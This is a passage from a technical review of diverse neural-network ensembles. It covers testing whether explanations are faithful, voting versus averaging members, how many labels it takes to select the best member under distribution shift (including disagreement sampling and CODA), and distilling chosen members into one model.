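*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) shows how far different measures can diverge when training acts on explanations. The researchers trained networks to recognise three types of brain tumour in 3,064 scan images from 233 patients. Their regulariser encourages the heat map of a flipped or cropped image to match the flipped or cropped heat map of the original. It does not compare ensemble members, so the study does not test a diversity penalty.

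The brightest point of the heat map lay inside the tumour in 36.0% of images, up from 27.2%, and the share of the heat inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. Akter and colleagues also tested faithfulness by altering the images. The insertion score, which measures the network's confidence as pixels are added to a blank image, most important first, improved from 0.73 to 0.78 (higher is better). The deletion score, which measures the confidence that remains as pixels are removed in the same order, worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better). A third test, which removes whole regions, gave 0.57 for both networks.

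The insertion and deletion scores differ by 0.37 both with and without the regulariser. That pattern would also appear if the regularised network were more confident on partly erased images, regardless of pixel order. Repeating the tests on each network with a random pixel order would help to show whether this is the cause. The differences between the two networks' scores are also about as large as the standard deviation between the five patient groups (0.06–0.07), and every run used the same seed.

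A heat map concentrated on the tumour might even be less faithful than one that extends beyond it. According to earlier work that Akter and colleagues cite, the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the scan a doctor selected. If the network uses that information, a faithful map should show it.

### A test of the separate claims

A sound test of faithfulness starts with planted features, such as a digit and a photograph that both determine the label in training. Because a model could use either feature or both, the researcher can also train control networks on data where only the digit predicts the label. Relying on the photograph would not help these networks, and randomising it should confirm that they don't. Before comparing ensembles, the researcher can then reject any explanation method that still highlights the photograph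 for the control networks.

The researcher can then measure reliance with the randomisation test described earlier, which needs no gradients. Randomise the digit and record the average absolute change in the ensemble's log-odds. Doing the same for the photograph and dividing by the total gives the reliance shares rₖ. If the explanation gives shares sₖ, its error is

½ Σₖ |sₖ − rₖ|.

If an ensemble's reliance shares are (0.9, 0.1), an explanation of (0.5, 0.5) has an error of 0.4. Blanking out pixels may give the network inputs unlike its training data, whereas swapping in parts of other real images keeps each part realistic.

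Testing stability requires retraining whole ensembles. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* offers a convenient measure, the average correlation between each run's explanation and the mean explanation of the other runs. This correlation rises with the number of runs, because averaging more explanations reduces the noise in the mean. In the noise model above with r = 0.25, it is 0.25 for two runs and 0.43 for ten, so a fair comparison between methods needs the same number of runs for each.

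*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) trains each network with a different part of the data left out, then separates examples that two networks both classify correctly from examples that only one does. The two networks' explanations should differ more on the second group. If they are equally similar on both, the explanation method may be stable because it is insensitive to the model. The reliance shares rₖ also need comparing across runs, because a faithful explanation has to change when the ensemble changes what it relies on.

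Completeness needs its own score, such as the number of planted features that substantially change at least one member's output when randomised. The same count for the averaged ensemble shows whether those features also affect its predictions.

The comparison should include dropout and a plain ensemble, each with the same tuning and computing budget as the penalised ensemble. It also needs a control penalty like the one El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. They added a fairness penalty to a language model that classifies human-rights cases. Classification performance stayed the same, but with all five random seeds, the words that the explanations ranked highest became less sufficient to reproduce the prediction. When they shuffled the word pairs on which the penalty was based, so that it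 no longer encoded anything about fairness, the explanations worsened in the same way. Without that control, they might have credited the effect to the fairness objective.

A penalty on gradient length alone would work as a control for a diversity penalty, since it changes the gradients without comparing the members. Ten runs each of the diversity penalty, the control penalty, dropout and the plain ensemble, with five members per ensemble, would require training 200 small networks. Black and colleagues trained more than that, 500, for a single tabular dataset.

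No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run this full test on a diversity penalty. El Kacemi and colleagues used several seeds and a control penalty, and Akter and colleagues used removal tests, but neither group planted features or trained an ensemble to be diverse.

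## Selecting or combining the members

After training produces members that rely on different features, someone still has to combine them or pick one. This choice can't be based on the training data, because all the members fit it.

### What the training data leave open

Two members that are each 99% accurate on data like the training data can disagree on at most 2% of such inputs, because they agree whenever both are right. Ordinary validation data can therefore hardly separate them, even if one relies on the animal in a photograph and the other on the background. Teney and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in BAR, whose activity photographs and labels could equally well define a task of recognising places. There is also no general rule about which kind of feature to prefer. Shape is usually the right evidence for birds, but they note that colour or texture may be better for traffic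 signs and medical images.

Validation accuracy can even favour the wrong member. If blue sky identifies birds in the training photographs more reliably than their outlines do, the member that relies on the sky will score higher. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that include cases where accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data rise together, and others where the two are unrelated or move in opposite directions.

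The choice therefore needs information from outside the training set. Many other methods for handling distribution shift need extra information during training, such as which environment each example came from. With a diverse set, a practitioner can supply the extra information after training, and needs only enough to choose between the finished networks.

### Voting and averaging

Combining all the members needs no extra information, but it relies on most of them being right. Suppose three features, each +1 or −1, all equal the label in training, and each of three members outputs one of them. After deployment, a feature might reverse and always give the wrong label, or become random noise. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote, with coin flips to break ties.

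| Members | Features that fail | Accuracy if they reverse | Accuracy if they turn to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 75% |

With two features reversed, the vote is wrong on every input, and getting the right answers requires selecting the third member. If there are only two members and one feature is reversed, every vote is a tie. A practitioner can at least detect a tie and could send those inputs to a person.

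Averaging scores can do worse than voting. Suppose the first of three members has log-odds of ±5 and the other two have ±2. If the correct label is +1 and only the first member's feature is reversed, the total is −5 + 2 + 2 = −1, so the average is wrong although the vote is right. Voting also fails if most members use the reversed feature, as when three of five use x₁. Diverse training often produces this kind of imbalance, since more members tend to use the easy features.

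Averaging can do badly on the four-block collages. Only one block is informative in each test set, so even four members that each read a different block perfectly would score only 69% by voting. The vote would be right on half the images and tied on another three-eighths, with ties broken at random. In 2022, Teney and colleagues reported that simple ensembling failed completely on this data.

Averaging works much better when no single feature determines the predictions. On ImageNet-R, Rubinstein and colleagues got 48.7% accuracy by averaging five diversified members, compared with 44.7% for a single network. The best of five plain members with varied training settings reached only 45.4%, even though the researchers used the test labels to pick it.

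They also averaged the members' weights into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one member. This reached 46.1% with five members and 46.5% with 50, so it kept only part of the gain. Their members share all but the last two layers of a pretrained network. Networks trained separately from scratch may order their hidden units differently, so averaging their weights could mix unrelated units.

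### How many labels a choice takes

The most direct way to choose is to label some inputs from the setting of use and keep the member that gets the most right. Let one member be 80% accurate and another 60%, a gap Δ of 0.2. Let d be the share of inputs on which exactly one of them is right. Each labelled input adds +1, 0 or −1 to the better member's lead. The average change is Δ and its variance is d − Δ², so the lead after n labels is z standard deviations above zero when

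n = z² (d − Δ²) / Δ².

If the members' errors are independent, d = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, and the formula becomes n = 10z². Limiting the chance of choosing wrongly to 5% (z = 1.645) requires about 27 labels.

With more candidates, a weak member is more likely to outscore the good one by chance. If M − 1 members are 60% accurate, holding each one's chance of outscoring the good member to 5%/(M − 1) is enough to keep the chance that any of them does to at most 5%.

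| Members compared | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 27 |
| 10 | 65 |
| 64 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 151 |

The number of labels needed to identify the best member grows slowly with the number of members but depends heavily on the accuracy gap. Telling an 80% member from 63 others at 78% would take about 8,300 labels, although a wrong choice would then lose only two percentage points of accuracy. The number also depends on how much the members' errors overlap. With 64 members and the original gap, it falls to about 40 labels if the good member is right wherever the others are, and rises to about 140 if their errors never coincide.

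The labels used to choose a member give an inflated estimate of its accuracy. If all 64 members were really 60% accurate and their errors were independent, the one that scored best on 100 labels would typically appear about 72% accurate. An unbiased estimate requires a separate set of labels.

Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test hospital's tumour images in Camelyon17, fewer than 1,000. Accuracy on this sample had a 99.87% correlation with accuracy on the hospital's test images. But the members that were most accurate at the test hospital were usually not the most accurate at the validation hospital, which was also absent from the training data. Labels from another shifted dataset are therefore a poor substitute for labels from the place where the model will be used.

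### A check for overfitting to the selection set

Researchers who report best-member accuracy choose that member using the test labels, so part of any gain could be luck. Teney and colleagues checked for this with the transfer test described earlier. The member chosen on the PACS art images had an AUC on VLCS, the second photograph collection, of 79.66 with the dot-product penalty and 74.57 without a penalty.

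A gain that came only from chance features of the art images should have disappeared on VLCS, so the result is evidence against pure overfitting. Measuring how much the accuracy on art was inflated would take fresh art images. VLCS also tests a different shift, because the training styles already included photographs. It is unclear how much the AUC varies between runs.

In the same experiment, a higher score on the selection set did not reliably carry over to VLCS, which weakens the case for selection. When Teney and colleagues combined the diversity penalty with a penalty on logit size, the best member scored 86.08% on art, above the unpenalised set's 85.71%, but its AUC on VLCS was 74.51, no better than the unpenalised member's. They also give no VLCS result for the average penalised member. The penalty may have improved most members on VLCS, in which case the gain owes little to selection.

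### Labelling the inputs on which members disagree

Labelling an input on which all members agree doesn't help to choose between them. In the two-member example with independent errors and two labels, the members disagree on 44% of inputs, and the better one is right on 73% of those. Choosing the better one takes about 11 labels if only disagreements are labelled, instead of 27. If one member is always right, each labelled disagreement rules out at least one other member, so M − 1 such labels are always enough to find it among M members. In the voting example with two reversed features, one label identifies the good member.

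To choose a head after DivDis training, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled inputs by the total distance between the heads' predictions, label those at the top, and keep the head that predicts the most of these labels correctly. They normally used 16 labels for two heads, but one label was enough on the digit-and-photograph task.

Someone with labels from the setting of use could also train on them directly. Lee and colleagues compared this with using the labels for selection, on data where the spurious feature predicted every training label. DivDis with four labels did better than two methods that trained on 128, one of which retrained only the last layer. Choosing between two finished classifiers takes much less information than fitting a new one, as long as one of them is good. Selection doesn't help, however many labels are available, if every member relies on the same spurious feature,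 which is why it hardly improved a plain ensemble.

Labelling the inputs on which members disagree most has drawbacks. These inputs may be blurred or mislabelled, and accuracy on them does not measure accuracy in ordinary use. The choice of inputs also depends on the members, so labelling has to wait until they are trained, whereas a random sample can be labelled in advance and reused to compare other ensembles.

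The best recent evidence on this strategy is mixed. Kay and colleagues collected 26 selection tasks with more than 3,500 models in total and compared several ways of choosing which inputs to label. Labelling the inputs the models disagreed on most did worse than random labelling on 14 of the tasks, though sometimes only slightly.

Their own method, CODA, also uses disagreement, but less directly. It adds up the models' predicted probabilities to get a provisional label for every input. It compares each model with these labels to initially estimate how often the model confuses one class with another, then uses these estimates to compute the probability that each model is the best. CODA then requests the label that should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best, updates the estimates and repeats. It was the best method on 18 of the 26 tasks. It found a model within one percentage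 point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in over half the tasks, and with fewer than 100 in over 80%.

The table shows how much the results varied. Each figure is the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the chosen model and the best one, averaged over the first 100 labels.

| Task | Random labels | Most disagreement | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
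| Sketches, with models adapted from clip art | 2.5 | 9.2 | 0.5 |
| CoLA, a language task | 3.7 | 1.7 | 22.3 |

On CoLA, where one class is much more common than the other, CODA chose a model that gave every input the same label. On Camelyon17, both alternatives did worse than random labelling.

CODA's provisional labels are particularly risky for diverse ensembles because they depend on the majority being roughly right. When two of three features are reversed, the consensus is wrong on every input, so the only good member initially looks like the worst. By default, CODA counts each new label as only a hundredth of an observation, so correcting this mistake could take many labels. The models in these tests were downloaded or trained with standard methods, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested CODA on members trained with a diversity penalty. Until one does, random labelling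 is the safer default for such members. The exception is when there are only two members, because labelling a random sample of their disagreements is then more efficient.

### Asking an expert to inspect the members

An expert who knows which feature should matter may be able to choose a member without any labels from the setting where the model will be used. On the collages, Teney and colleagues averaged the size of each member's input gradients over ten test images, and the resulting maps showed which block each member used. Lee and colleagues needed only one training image to tell their two heads apart. Both heads predicted the same label, but one head's heat map highlighted the digit and the other's the photograph. Where people have already outlined the objects in a dataset, a program could compare the heat maps with the outlines.

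This works when the candidate features occupy different places and the expert knows which one is intended. It is harder when both features belong to the same object, or when the members differ only in which channels of a feature extractor they use. An expert may also prefer the member whose explanation looks more familiar, which was a risk with the creatinine plots in the intensive-care study. Since gradients can misrepresent what a network relies on, the expert should use the maps to form a shortlist and then randomise the suspect feature in each shortlisted member.

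### Distilling chosen members into one model

Sometimes several members are worth keeping, for example because each uses a fragment of the intended feature. Teney and colleagues merge such members by extending the fine-tuning stage described earlier, which trains each member on only the pixels where its gradient is the largest. They train a new network from scratch, without a diversity penalty, on images that keep the pixels of all the chosen members and have the rest randomised. They use the original labels for this training, not the members' predictions as in the knowledge distillation described earlier.

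The procedure starts with the two members that do best on a labelled validation set from shifted data. It keeps merging pairs as long as accuracy on that set improves, usually for two or three rounds. Each round compares more candidates on the same labels, which increases the risk of overfitting to them.

The gains over selecting a single member were small. On the collages, three rounds raised the average accuracy from 84.8% to 85.4%. Each test set had its own merged network, which used mainly one block, so these averages don't show that one network learned to use all four blocks. On Camelyon17, fine-tuning and distillation together raised accuracy from 81.6% to 82.5%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

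Distillation can remove features the practitioner has rejected, but it can't ensure that the new network uses all the remaining features. If x₁ is unreliable and the merged images keep x₂ and x₃, simplicity bias may lead the network to rely only on the easier of the two. Randomising x₂ and x₃ separately in the finished network's inputs would show whether it relies on both.
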